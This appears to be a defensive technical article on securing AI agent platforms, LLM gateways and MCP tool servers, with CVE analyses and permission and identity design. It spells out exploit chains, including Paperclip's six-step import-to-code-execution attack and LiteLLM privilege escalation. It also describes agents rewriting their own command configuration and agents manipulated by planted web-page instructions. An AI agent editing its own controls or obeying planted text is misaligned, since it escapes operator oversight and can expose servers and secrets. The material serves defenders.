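An operator who judged the Starlette flaw by its score alone might have delayed the upgrade. SecWest's *BadHost* argues that the score, a moderate 6.5, greatly understates the harm to the many AI tools built on Starlette. The objection is fair, although a library's score can hardly account for everything that applications do with the library. CISA added LiteLLM's command flaw to the KEV catalog in June. GCVE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) record shows that CISA added the Starlette flaw on 2 September, with a deadline of 16 September and a note that attackers could combine the two flaws.

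Attackers have used the command flaw against decoys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes a fake tool server that installed a cryptocurrency miner, then answered LiteLLM's connection test correctly, so the test appeared to succeed. Wiz also says other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks using the combined flaws, but the KEV entry for Starlette lists ransomware use as unknown.

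Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromise of a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers ran commands from the gateway's process and searched its environment variables for provider keys, the master key and the database password. They then copied the database tables that hold model settings and virtual keys. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers entered through the exposed gateway and considers the intrusion consistent with the combined flaws. However, an attacker with a valid key could have done the same with the command flaw alone, so the case does not prove that anyone used the Host header bypass.

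### Which defense stops which attack

| Defense | Web page in the browser | Reverse proxy | Malformed Host header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host header checked against a fixed list | Stops DNS rebinding, but not the OpenClaw attack | No | Yes, if the check comes before sign-in |
| Origin header checked against a fixed list | Stops other sites' WebSockets, and DNS rebinding if the server also refuses requests without the header | No | No |
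| Token required even locally | Stops DNS rebinding, but not a page that has stolen the token | Yes | No, because the flaw skips the token check |
| Unix socket with file permissions | Yes | No | Only if no proxy forwards requests to it |
| Explicit list of trusted proxies | No | Yes | No |
| Confirmation before connecting to a new address | Stops the OpenClaw token leak only | No | No |

The fixed lists matter because in DNS rebinding the Host and Origin headers both contain the attacker's site name, so a server that only compares the two will find that they match. SonicWall found that one rule in OpenClaw's later versions accepts a connection when these headers match, which leaves the token or password as the remaining barrier to a rebinding attack.

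Requiring a token gives strong protection in that situation. Browsers store cookies and saved tokens separately for each site, so a page loaded from the attacker's domain cannot use those that belong to localhost. Requiring a token also prevents agents on the same machine from calling the API as an administrator, as long as they cannot read the operator's token.

A Unix socket is a connection point that appears as a file, and the operating system uses the file's permissions to decide which accounts may connect. Web pages cannot open one, so it suits a command-line client but not a control page in the browser. A developer who adds a small web server to connect the page to the socket recreates the original problem. File permissions also don't distinguish between programs running under the same account, so an agent that runs under the operator's account can open the socket too.

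Upgrading is the reliable fix for the malformed Host header. As a workaround, X41 D-Sec suggests a proxy that rejects invalid headers, such as nginx or Apache. LiteLLM's developers call this a stopgap and warn that an nginx proxy that passes on the caller's Host value may not give full protection. An operator who has to rely on a proxy temporarily should test that it rejects requests with malformed Host headers.

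Confirmation prompts protect only users who read them, and someone who just wants the page to load may not see why an unfamiliar server address matters. The prompt should show the full address and explain that the page will send a credential there.

For a platform with a browser-based control page, the most useful combination is to require a token from every caller and check both headers against fixed lists. Operators should check that their software enforces the lists. The MCP project warns developers of tool servers to validate the Origin header, but a July 2026 GCVE advisory reports that the HTTP component of MCP's Ruby toolkit checked neither header. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* entry describes a tool server that gained a list of permitted hosts in version 0.25.0. Its developers set the list to accept every host by default to avoid breaking existing installations. Operators who install the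 update therefore get a warning at startup but no protection until they fill in the list.

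## What a signed-in user or agent may do

Most platforms use roles and scopes to decide what an authenticated caller may do. A role is a named set of rights, such as "viewer" or "administrator". A scope limits where those rights apply, for example to one company's agents or to a few routes. A route is an API operation with its own address, such as creating an agent. A per-route check compares the caller's rights with those the route requires.

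Paperclip's *Company Administration* describes four roles for people in a company. Owners have full access, admins can create agents and invite people, operators (a role in the product, not the people who run the installation) can assign tasks, and viewers can only read. Separately, an instance administrator controls the whole installation. A company can also give a member individual rights, which stay in place when the member's role changes, so someone demoted from admin to viewer may still be able to create agents.

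The effect of a forgotten check depends on the server's default. If the server refuses every request that no rule allows, a route without a rule doesn't work, and the developer finds out the first time somebody tries it. If the server relies on each route to refuse unauthorized callers, a route without a check is open to everyone, and no failed request alerts the developer.

Paperclip worked the second way. Layani found that in authenticated mode, which is meant for shared installations, the server could label a request without credentials "no actor" and continue processing it. Each route then had to reject such callers itself.

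### Paperclip's import flaw, step by step

Exploiting CVE-2026-41679 took six API calls, most of which used a feature as its developers intended. The reporter's script completed the calls in under 30 seconds, according to GCVE's copy of the original advisory, *GHSA-68QG-G8MG-6PR7* (2026).

The attacker began by registering an account. Paperclip's code kept email verification off, and registration was open unless the operator set an environment variable that the deployment guide did not mention. Paperclip lacked a rule requiring strangers to get an invitation or approval before they could use an account, and version 2026.416.0 did not add one. Layani explains that registration stayed open to suit how Paperclip brings in new users.

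Next, the attacker obtained a lasting credential. Paperclip's command-line client gets its key by creating a request, called a challenge, that a signed-in person approves in the browser. Approval activates a board API key tied to that person's account. Anyone could create a challenge, and no rule stopped people from granting themselves a lasting credential, because the server did not check whether the approver was also the requester. Neither Paperclip's *v2026.416.0* (2026) release notes nor Layani's account of the fix mentions a change to this step.

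Even a newly registered account with no company counted as a board user, according to GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026). The key therefore gave the attacker lasting access more than extra privileges. It kept working without the browser session, which made it convenient to use in a script.

The third step was importing a company. Only an instance administrator could create a company directly, but any board user could create one by importing it. The file that defined the company routes did not load the shared function for checking administrators, although other route files used it. The missing rule is that two routes with the same result should require the same right. Version 2026.416.0 fixed this step. Previewing an import and carrying it out now go through one shared check, which requires instance administrator rights for a new company and company access for an existing one.

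The imported bundle contained an agent with a process adapter and a command. Paperclip stored these settings without validating them, and it lacked a rule requiring someone with authority over the server to approve a command before the platform could run it. Version 2026.416.0 limited who could import a new company, and later hardening limited what a bundle could contain. Layani reports that Paperclip now validates adapter types and excludes the process and HTTP adapters from what it calls agent-safe imports.

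Finally, the attacker woke the agent. The wake route required access to the agent's company, which the attacker had because they had just created the company. The check worked as designed, but the platform lacked a separate permission for starting an agent. Such a permission would keep whoever supplies a command from also running it. Layani describes no such change in version 2026.416.0. The upgrade stops the attack earlier by preventing the attacker from creating their own company.

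The original advisory and Layani's later report disagree about the root cause. Layani's report identifies it as the mismatch between direct creation and import. According to the advisory, the import was only the route to code execution, and the "real problem" was that any stranger could become a lasting board user. The advisory recommended making four changes together: closing registration by default, forbidding self-approval, requiring email verification and fixing the import. Paperclip's maintainers fixed the import and several related routes, but open sign-up and self-approved keys remained after the upgrade.

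Six days after the advisory appeared, GitLab published an entry for another flaw that supported the broader diagnosis. Any new account could exploit it (CVSS 9.9). The routes for managing agents' API keys checked only that the caller was a board user, so a stranger could create a key for any agent in any company. The server tied the new key to the victim's company, so the key passed every later company check. Closed registration would have kept strangers from exploiting either flaw.

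The advisory at first listed 2026.410.0 as the fixed version, but GitLab's entry shows that the first patch did not cover the agent-key routes. Version 2026.416.0 fixes both, so operators should run that version or later.

### Routes that forgot to refuse

Layani also found routes that needed no account. OSV's *GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives them a joint severity score of 8.3 and lists 2026.416.0 as the fixed version.

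| Route | What a caller without credentials received | Change that Layani describes |
|---|---|---|
| Issues linked to an agent's run | Task data from any company, given a valid run identifier | The caller must have access to the company |
| Command-line sign-in challenge | A challenge and a key that works once someone approves it | None |
| Instructions for agents | API addresses, sign-in conventions and the procedure for creating agents | Sign-in, with separate routes for invited newcomers |
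| Health check | Version, deployment mode and setup status | A shorter response for callers who have not signed in |

The first route exposed the most sensitive data. A caller had to know a run's identifier, which is impractical to guess but can leak through logs, error messages and shared links. Every other route in the same source file checked the caller's company, but the developers had missed this one.

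OSV's entry recommends requiring sign-in for the challenge route as well. That would be awkward because a command-line client without a credential needs a way to request one. The route can reasonably stay public if challenges expire quickly and the approval step, which was the weak step in Paperclip, is strict.

The entry also proposes that the server reject any request without an identity before it reaches a route, unless that route is on a short list of public ones, such as the health check, sign-in, sign-up and webhooks (addresses that outside services call to report events). This would have protected the run data and the agent instructions even though their own checks were missing.

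Requiring sign-in by default would not have stopped the import flaw or the agent-key flaw, because those callers had signed in. The server also has to deny signed-in callers by default unless they have the required permission. Each route declares the permission it requires, and the server will not serve a route that has no declaration.

Paperclip's maintainers have mostly worked on existing routes. Paperclip's *v2026.427.0* (2026) release notes, from 27 April, describe tighter checks on routes for companies, agents, plugins, adapters, costs, invitations and issues, with regression tests for the audited routes. The *v2026.525.0* (2026) notes report that changes to issue and agent assignments now go through a shared authorization service. Neither set of notes mentions refusing requests by default, and the tests for audited routes do not cover routes added later.

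### An agent that could edit its own settings

Paperclip's agents call the platform's API with their own keys. In versions before 2026.416.0, an agent could also use its key to update its own record, including its adapter configuration.

One field in that configuration holds a command that prepares the agent's working folder, and the server runs it on its own machine before the agent starts. An agent, or anyone who had stolen its key, could therefore write a command into the field and have the server execute it. OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026) scores the flaw 8.8. Separating the agent from the server would not have helped, since the agent only had to change a setting to make the server run the command.

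The same access led to a second flaw, in another field, which names the agent's instruction file. The server read whatever path the field contained, so an agent could read any file open to the server's account, such as private keys or database credentials, according to OSV's *GHSA-3pw3-v88x-xj24* (2026). The API accepted any field in the adapter configuration without separating harmless settings from dangerous ones. According to the entry, the path setting is a feature for operators but becomes a vulnerability when the agent controls it.

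An agent must therefore not be able to write the configuration that governs it. This rule should cover the adapter, command, arguments, environment variables, working folder, instruction file, tool servers, sandbox settings, budget and permissions. An agent can safely change a few descriptive fields, which the server should keep on a list of permitted fields. The advisory for CVE-2026-41208, which the software security company Endor Labs reproduces, recommends using such a list and reserving the command field for board users or administrators. Listing the forbidden fields instead is weaker because the list can become outdated, as OpenClaw's list of protected settings did.

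Agents can also break the rule indirectly. In Paperclip, some agents can hire others. An agent that cannot edit its own command has the same power if it can create a second agent with any command. Two agents that can edit each other are no safer than one that can edit itself. The rule also has to cover objects that the agent's run depends on. GitLab's *GHSA-vr7g-88fq-vhq3* (2026) describes a cleanup command stored with a workspace, the folder an agent works in. A caller could change the command through the API, and the server ran it when someone archived the workspace.

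An agent may legitimately need a different configuration, such as another tool or a larger budget, and it can request the change. In August, Paperclip (2026) introduced a feature in which an agent proposes a specific action and a person approves or declines it. A configuration proposal should contain the exact change, and the server should apply only that version. Otherwise, an agent could alter the request after the person has read it.

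### How LiteLLM users became administrators

LiteLLM's default users may call models and manage their own virtual keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows how such a user could combine flaws to gain administrator rights and run code on the gateway. Obsidian's researchers rate this chain of flaws 9.9.

LiteLLM first checks whether a caller may reach a route. The code that handles the route then checks which records and fields the caller may change. This arrangement is sound as long as the second check does not depend on the first having worked.

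In CVE-2026-47101 the first check failed. A LiteLLM virtual key can carry a list of permitted routes, meant to narrow what the key can do. But when the owner's role did not allow a route, LiteLLM still let the request through if the route was on the key's list. The code that created keys checked only that users were creating keys for themselves, and stored the list they supplied. A default user could therefore create a key for administrators' routes.

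A restriction should only remove rights. A key should give access only to routes that both its owner's role and the key's own list allow. LiteLLM's first check in effect accepted routes that either one allowed. The same principle applies when an agent passes a delegated token to another program.

On 9 April 2026, LiteLLM's developers barred ordinary users from setting the list. Other functions that wrote keys had the same gap, so the full fix took three code changes, the last two on 24 April.

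CVE-2026-47102 was a failure of the second check. When users updated their own records, LiteLLM verified whose record it was but not which fields they changed, and one of those fields was the user's role. An organization's administrator could reach this function with ordinary rights and become administrator of the whole gateway. A default user needed the first flaw to do the same. The developers added a check on individual fields in version 1.83.10-stable.

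CVE-2026-40217 was a flaw in the feature that runs custom Python code to filter requests. The environment meant to restrict this code did not do so reliably, and both Obsidian Security and X41 D-Sec found ways to run commands on the server. Since version 1.82.0-stable, only administrators can submit such code. Version 1.83.10-stable also replaced the filter that screened the code with a purpose-built sandbox.

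Version 1.83.14-stable, released on 25 April, was the first to fully fix all three. Operators who have installed a release that corrects the Host header problem, such as 1.84.3, already have these fixes.

A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-35029, could be exploited on its own. LiteLLM (2026) confirms that the route for changing the gateway's running configuration did not check the caller's role, so any authenticated user could call it. That user could then read files from the server, take over the administrator's account and run code. Version 1.83.0 restricts the route to administrators. According to OSV (2026), no setting fixes the flaw in older versions, so the only workaround is to limit who receives keys.

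Attackers looked for this route. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports roughly 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to the administrative routes of its decoy gateways between February and June 2026. About 1,000 of them went to the configuration route, starting on 7 April, the day after the flaw was published. Attempts to read secret files followed between 5 and 12 May.

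But the requests overwhelmingly carried either no key or a default master key, and Zenity Labs saw no low-privilege keys in use. A caller with a working master key is already an administrator and does not need the flaw. The records show that attackers knew what they could do with the route, but not that anyone exploited the missing role check. Zenity Labs did confirm in lab tests of version 1.74.0 that a read-only account was enough to exploit it.

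Administrators of even a fully patched LiteLLM gateway can run commands on its machine by registering tool servers that the gateway starts there. Obsidian Security demonstrated this on version 1.88.0 and calls it a trade-off rather than a bug. It advises operators to treat the administrator role as access to the machine and to verify every account that holds it. After a suspected attack, operators should also inspect LiteLLM's callbacks, which are extension code that can run on every request, because callbacks loaded from the configuration file do not appear on the administrator's web page.

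### Designing the permissions

Developers can avoid the mismatch behind the import flaw by attaching permission rules to effects, so that every route with a given effect calls the same function to check permission. For example, two routes create a company, and three routes in Paperclip let a caller run a command they supplied: importing a company, editing an agent and editing a workspace. Route names are a poor guide to these effects, since "import" and "update" both sound harmless. Developers can instead search the code for every place where the server starts a process or opens a file, then trace back to the routes that can influence it.

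A second person should approve any key that lasts for months, belongs to an agent or carries administrator rights. Requiring this for every command-line sign-in would be tiresome, and many products let people approve their own terminals. That is acceptable if the key expires within hours and has no more rights than the person's session. An operator who works alone can instead require the second authentication factor again and send an alert whenever the server issues a key.

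Approval only helps if the server knows who approved. Paperclip's approval routes used to accept the approver's name from the request. According to GitLab's *GHSA-p7mm-r948-4q3q* (2026), a board user with access to a company could therefore record a decision as someone else's, for example the chief executive's. The flaw's severity score is only 4.3, because it did not let anyone approve anything they could not already approve. It is worse for an audit trail than the score suggests, since investigators would question the wrong person. OpenClaw had a related problem in its connection to the messaging service QQ. Before version 2026.5.18, people who were not designated approvers could press the buttons that approved commands, according to an advisory entry from the security company Corgea. The server should take the approver's identity from the session and check it against the list of people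 who may approve.

Imported agents need a review before their first run. Paperclip's import page shows each agent's adapter and lets the user change it, which helps an honest user who has downloaded someone else's company but doesn't help when the person importing is the attacker. In March, Paperclip began importing companies with their agents' timers off and advised users to verify the adapter configuration before turning the timers on. This prevents scheduled runs but not the import attack, in which the attacker woke the agent manually.

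A stronger control is to hold new agents until somebody else approves them, which Paperclip supports as a company setting. According to Paperclip's *v2026.428.0* (2026) release notes, the setting is now off by default for newly created and imported companies, so operators who rely on it have to turn it on for each one. Existing companies keep their choice. Because the setting belongs to the company, the person who imports a company can also decide whether its agents need approval. An installation-wide requirement would be safer for agents that run commands on the server. The reviewer should see each agent's full command, arguments and environment variables, as well as its name and description.

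Permission to edit an agent's configuration should be separate from permission to start the agent. A support engineer may need to restart a stuck agent without being able to change what it runs, and a developer may prepare a configuration that someone else puts into service. Even with separate permissions, an editor can change the command and wait for a schedule or an unsuspecting colleague to start the agent. The platform should therefore start only approved versions of a configuration and require a new approval after each edit. Small teams that find this slow could require approval only for changes to the fields that determine what the server executes.

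### Testing every route as every role

A permission test signs in with a particular role, calls a route and checks whether the server allows or refuses the request. The matrix below gives the expected results for a shared platform whose agents run commands on the server. It is stricter than Paperclip's own roles because it lets only an instance administrator change a command.

| Operation | New account without a company | Company member | Agent with its own key | Instance administrator |
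|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a company, directly or by import | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Read the data of a run | Refuse | Own company only | Own company only | Allow |
| Change the command an agent runs | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Start an agent with an approved configuration | Refuse | Own company only | Own company only | Allow |
| Approve a lasting key | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Only if someone else requested it |

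The 20 cells need at least 25 tests, because each of the five conditional cells requires one request that should succeed and one that should fail. A test suite with only one company in its database would miss half the company checks.

Several of the flaws correspond to a single cell. An attacker with a new account could create a company by importing it, and an agent could change its own command. For the routes in GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j, the suite also needs to test a caller with no credentials, who should be refused everywhere except on the public list.

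An operation in the matrix may have several routes, and the tests must cover all of them. The tests should get the list of routes from the running server, not from a hand-maintained file. The test run should fail if a route has no expected result for some role, so that whoever adds a route has to decide who may use it. Routes that update records also need tests for individual fields. LiteLLM was right to let users edit their own records, but a test that changed only a user's display name would have passed even though users could also change their own role.

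After the server refuses a request, the tests also have to read the record again, because the server can return an error after storing the change. In Paperclip, the unguarded run route returned a success code and an empty list for an identifier that did not exist, so a tester who looked only for leaked data might have considered the route safe.

A matrix catches mistakes only where its expected results are correct. Paperclip's developers treated import as moving data, so they might well have wrongly written "allow" for it. Someone who knows what the server executes should review the expected results, especially for routes that accept files, templates or free-form settings. After each upgrade, operators can run a smaller version of the matrix on a test copy of their own installation, with one account per role and two companies.

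## Identities and credentials for agents and tool servers

A platform can apply different permissions to different agents only if each agent has its own identity, and often they don't. A typical operator creates one long-lived key for a service, such as a code host, and puts it in an environment variable that the platform passes to every agent. If twenty agents share this key, it must carry every permission that any of them needs, so an agent that only needs to read documentation to check it can also write to every repository.

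An attacker who takes over the documentation agent can read the variable and gain all those rights. The key works from any machine and keeps working after the agent exits. The code host's log shows one caller for all twenty agents, so investigators cannot tell which agent leaked the key. Revoking the key stops all twenty. The same environment often also contains a database password and a model provider's key.

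IAMDevBox, a blog on identity management, cites an analysis of over 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. These figures are secondhand and cover published code, not servers in use. Some of the static keys are deliberate, since the MCP specification calls for tool servers that run as a local child process to take their credentials from the environment.

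### How a running agent proves what it is

Workload identity replaces the stored key with evidence of which program is running:

1. The infrastructure that starts the agent records which program it started and under which account. It can vouch for the agent because it launched it, so the agent needs no password.
2. An issuer checks this evidence and returns a signed token. The token contains the agent's name, an expiry time and an audience, which is the service that may accept it.
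3. The agent sends the token with its request to that service.
4. The service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and confirms that the token is meant for it and has not expired. It then looks up what this agent may do.

An attacker who copies the token can use it at only one service, and only until it expires. A short lifetime doesn't stop an attacker who controls the agent, because they can keep requesting new tokens.

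On Kubernetes, every pod (a group of containers that run together) has a service account, and the cluster can place a token for that account in the pod as a file. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate account for each agent and each class of tool server. Agents that all run under the default account would share one identity. Tokens should be short-lived and have a fixed audience. Pods that don't call the cluster's API, particularly sandboxes that run agent-written code, should get no token.

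The large cloud providers accept these cluster identities. The operator maps service accounts to cloud roles in advance, and the agent then receives short-lived credentials for its role. Amazon offers this as EKS Pod Identity and IAM Roles for Service Accounts, Microsoft as Entra Workload ID, and Google as Workload Identity Federation for GKE. The operator no longer has to store a cloud key, and the provider's audit log records which role made each request. This helps only if the agent cannot get the machine's own, often broader, credentials from the metadata service.

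SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads across clusters and on machines outside Kubernetes. SPIRE, which implements the standard, examines a running process and issues it a short-lived certificate or token. Two programs with such certificates can identify each other through mutual TLS, so neither has to send a token that an attacker could copy and reuse.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has adopted a draft on agent identity. The draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), proposes using existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. According to API Evangelist's summary of the same title, it treats an agent as a workload, gives it exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name, and binds that identifier to short-lived credentials. The working group's own version has replaced the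 original text. It is still a draft, so details may change, but an operator who adopts workload identity now is unlikely to have to undo the work.

Operators also have to decide what counts as one agent. If a hundred people start the same agent and every run shares one service account, the services it calls cannot tell the runs apart. Giving each run its own identity solves this, but requires creating and deleting identities as runs start and stop.

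### Acting for a user

The agent's own token identifies the agent but not who gave it the task. If a developer, Maya, asks an agent to repair a failing test, the repository's tool server needs to identify both Maya and the agent.

OAuth token exchange can supply this information. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request in which a program gives the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, one token and receives another. Here the platform's gateway sends Maya's token as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It also specifies the target service and the rights the task needs. The authorization server validates both tokens and, if its policy allows the delegation, returns a new one with contents like these:

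| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | maya | The user who authorized the work |
| act.sub | test-fixer, run 4821 | The agent doing the work |
| aud | repository-tools | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | code:read branch:write | What the task needs |
| exp | 14:10, ten minutes after issue | When the token stops working |

Tokens may also contain a client_id field. According to McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, this field identifies the registered OAuth client, not the user or the acting agent. On an agent platform, the registered client may well be the platform itself, in which case every agent would have the same client_id. A tool server that relied on this field to recognize agents would then be unable to distinguish between them.

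Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, as in the table. An impersonation token would identify only Maya, and the tool server would log the change as hers. The standard permits both and leaves the choice to the authorization server, so a product can support token exchange without recording the agent.

The standard leaves other choices to the operator. The authorization server may accept exchange requests from programs that have not authenticated, but then anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens. Revoking Maya's original token does not necessarily cancel the new one, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. This is a good reason to keep the new token's lifetime short. If a program requests several services and several scopes together, the resulting token carries every scope at every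 service, so it is safer to request a token for one service at a time.

### Why the rights have to overlap

The tool server should allow an action only if Maya may do it, the agent may do it and the task's scope covers it. If U, A and T are the sets of actions that the user, the agent and the task allow, the permitted set is their intersection, U ∩ A ∩ T. The token supplies T and the two names, and the tool server looks up the rights that go with the names. In this example the agent also serves the payroll team but may not touch release branches:

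| Action | Maya | Agent | Task scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Push a fix to a working branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read the payroll code | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Push to a release branch | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Delete an old branch | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

The "code:read" scope does not specify a repository, so it allows reading the payroll code. Scopes are often this coarse, so they cannot replace the other two checks.

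Suppose an intern who may only read the shop's code asks the same agent to push a change. If the tool server received only the agent's credential, it would accept the push, letting the intern use the agent's broader rights. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A delegated token limits the request to rights that both the intern and the agent hold, so the tool server refuses the push.

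Planted text is harder to defend against. If Maya's agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, the token still contains Maya's name, and her rights still apply. Only the agent's limits and the task's scope reduce the damage. The platform should therefore set the scope from the task before the agent reads anything, because a manipulated agent could otherwise request a wide one.

Some runs have no user. For example, an agent that checks backups every night acts on its own behalf, so the permitted set is A ∩ T, and the agent's own rights need to be small. Storing an administrator's token for these unsupervised runs would give the agent all the administrator's rights.

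For agents that manage a Kubernetes cluster, Podala Narasimha suggests impersonation headers, with which an agent asks the cluster to treat a request as a particular user's. The cluster then checks the user's permissions and logs both identities. A narrow rule should limit whom the agent may impersonate. The cluster no longer checks the agent's own permissions for the action, so the agent is not limited to the permissions it shares with the user. The paper's sample policy, which forbids agents to delete workloads, applies to requests from accounts in the agents' namespace, so it would not match a request that an agent makes under Maya's name. An operator who uses both controls has to write the policy to cover impersonated requests too.

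Delegation gets harder when one agent hands work to another. A token can list earlier actors inside the entry for the current one, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no interoperable rules for extending or validating such a chain. McGuinness finds a similar gap even for a single actor, because existing specifications do not represent delegation consistently across token types. Both documents are drafts that propose remedies. Until vendors agree on one, an operator who combines products should test each tool server by having an agent that lacks a required permission send a request on behalf of a user who has it. If the server accepts the request, it is probably ignoring the agent's identity.

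### What MCP requires

The current MCP revision was released on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Authorization remains optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), but tool servers that support it and are reached over HTTP should follow the OAuth-based procedure.

The procedure starts when a client calls a tool server without a token. The server rejects the call and returns the location of its authorization server's details. The client then opens a browser so the user can approve the access. It must include the tool server's address in a "resource" parameter both when it requests approval and when it requests the token. It then sends the token in a header with every request. The tool server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it, and must not "accept or transit any other tokens."

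Clients have had to name the intended server in a parameter since the June 2025 revision, as Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* notes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the parameter binds a token to that server only if the authorization server supports the feature. Clients must send it either way, so an operator cannot tell from their requests whether the tokens are restricted. The tool server has to reject any token that it cannot confirm was meant for it.

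The July revision also affects how servers recognize callers because it removed protocol-level sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart's contents, now issues an identifier that the client returns as an ordinary argument. The server must not treat this identifier as proof of who is calling. Ideally, it stores the identifier with the user named in the verified token and rejects it from anyone else.

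Another rule protects clients that use many authorization servers, one of which may be malicious. That server could try to trick the client into sending it a code or token issued by an honest server. Clients must now record which issuer they expect and compare it with the issuer named in the response. If the response names no issuer and the authorization server has not announced that it includes one, the client may proceed, so the protection depends on the server as well as the client.

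The rules on scope suit a client with a user present better than an unattended agent. When a token lacks a needed right, the server responds with the scopes it requires, and a client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both those scopes and the ones it requested before. So over a long session, the agent's rights can only grow. A platform can counter this by starting each task with a fresh authorization and having someone other than the agent approve added scopes. Companies can also manage access centrally through an identity provider extension that the Model Context Protocol project now lists as stable.

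### Why a tool server should not forward tokens

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids token passthrough, which would occur if the repository tool server received a token meant for the code host and passed it on. The ban applies even though passthrough saves the server's developers the work of obtaining a second token and the code host still checks the one it gets.

If the tool server accepts the code host's tokens, a client can use the same token to call the code host directly and bypass the tool server's rate limits and request checks. The tool server may be unable to read the token and therefore unable to tell its callers apart, and the code host's log may attribute the requests to the wrong source. Someone with a stolen token can take data through the tool server. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the tokens that service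 receives to access the others.

The tool server should instead obtain a separate token for the code host. Token exchange was designed for this. The standard's example shows a service trading the token it received for a new one that is valid for one minute at a backend service.

Confused deputy problems can remain even when a tool server uses a separate token. Some tool servers connect many clients to an outside service but identify themselves to that service with one fixed client ID. After a user approves the connection once, the outside service may remember the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a new client with the tool server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker's client gets access that the user never granted it. The tool server must ask for the user's consent separately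 for each client before contacting the outside service, and show the client's name, the requested rights and the address that will receive the token.

### How LiteLLM's MCP endpoint let strangers in

CVE-2026-59822, which let any string pass as a key at LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, arose from an attempt to support OAuth tokens that the gateway could not check itself. According to the CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026) record, the code replaced a failed key check with an empty identity record and let the request continue. It did not check whether the requested tool server used OAuth, so an invented token worked even for servers that relied entirely on LiteLLM to block unauthorized callers. Wiz notes that the empty record had no restrictions, which gave unidentified callers full access to the MCP tools. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) entry confirms that an attacker could list the configured tools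 and call them. The attacker did not need the tools' credentials because the gateway was already connected to the services behind them.

The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.2 under the older version 3.1. It did not give the attacker administrator rights or, by itself, let them run commands on the gateway's machine. The harm depends on which tools the gateway offers, so an attacker could do much less with only a weather lookup than with a deployment system.

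LiteLLM 1.84.0 accepts an unrecognized token only if every tool server in the request is set to use OAuth. According to Corgea's analysis of the fix, it also refuses the request if it cannot determine which server the caller wants. For OAuth servers, the gateway still relies on the tool server to check the token, so an operator who marks a server as OAuth should confirm that the server itself rejects an invented token. Read strictly, MCP's rule against passing on other services' tokens also forbids this arrangement, because LiteLLM's endpoint appears to clients as an MCP server. A defender could answer that the gateway only relays the token to the server it was meant for.

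The fix came out in April. Expert Insights reports that Wiz saw an attack on its decoys on 7 July, a day before the CVE record appeared. CISA's assessment in that record, dated 9 July, lists no known exploitation, and the flaw entered the KEV catalog only on 2 September. Wiz describes callers using one-character tokens to ask which models were available. These requests show that attackers were probing for the weakness, but they don't show how many real gateways the attackers entered or which tools they used there.

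Operators who cannot upgrade yet can block the MCP routes at a proxy in front of LiteLLM. Corgea also advises searching the logs for a failed sign-in followed by a successful request to list or call tools. Operators who find this sequence have to review the gateway and every service the tools could reach.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's hands

Many services accept only an API key, so workload identity and token exchange cannot remove every long-lived secret. The operator can still keep such a key away from the agent by using a credential proxy. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy identifies the agent, checks that it may call the service, adds the key and forwards the request. A tool server with its own credential gives similar protection, but offers a fixed set of actions instead of forwarding arbitrary requests.

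The proxy must tie each key to a destination. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could address a request to the attacker's server, and the proxy would add the key to it. The proxy must also remove the key from responses, because some services repeat the request's headers in error messages. Setup takes some work because the proxy has to decrypt the agent's outgoing traffic to add the key, and has to sign requests for services that require it.

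*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source agent platform that keeps secrets in the tool servers. Agyn runs each agent in a Kubernetes pod, with the agent in one container and each tool server in its own. The containers have separate files and processes, and the platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it, never to the agent's. Each agent receives its own certificate when it starts. The platform's gateway reads the agent's identity from the mutual TLS connection and passes it to the services behind the gateway. By default, Agyn stops the pod and deletes the identity after five idle minutes.

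The containers share the loopback address, so although a compromised tool server cannot read another server's files, it could connect to that server's port and call its tools unless that server requires a token. The secrets are also part of an agent definition that several teams may share. If two users with different rights start the same agent, its tool server may use the same credential for both, so hiding the secret does not solve the confused deputy problem.

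Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn with four other platforms and credit only Agyn with full credential isolation. They mark it as absent in Google AX and in kagent, which puts model credentials in environment variables. They rate Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents as "partial support or unknown status". Both authors work for the company that develops Agyn, and they do not report testing any of the platforms. The rating for the Amazon and Anthropic products doesn't distinguish partial support from unknown status, so it gives a buyer no reason to reject either product. The kagent finding is more useful because an operator can check in a few minutes whether model credentials are in environment variables.

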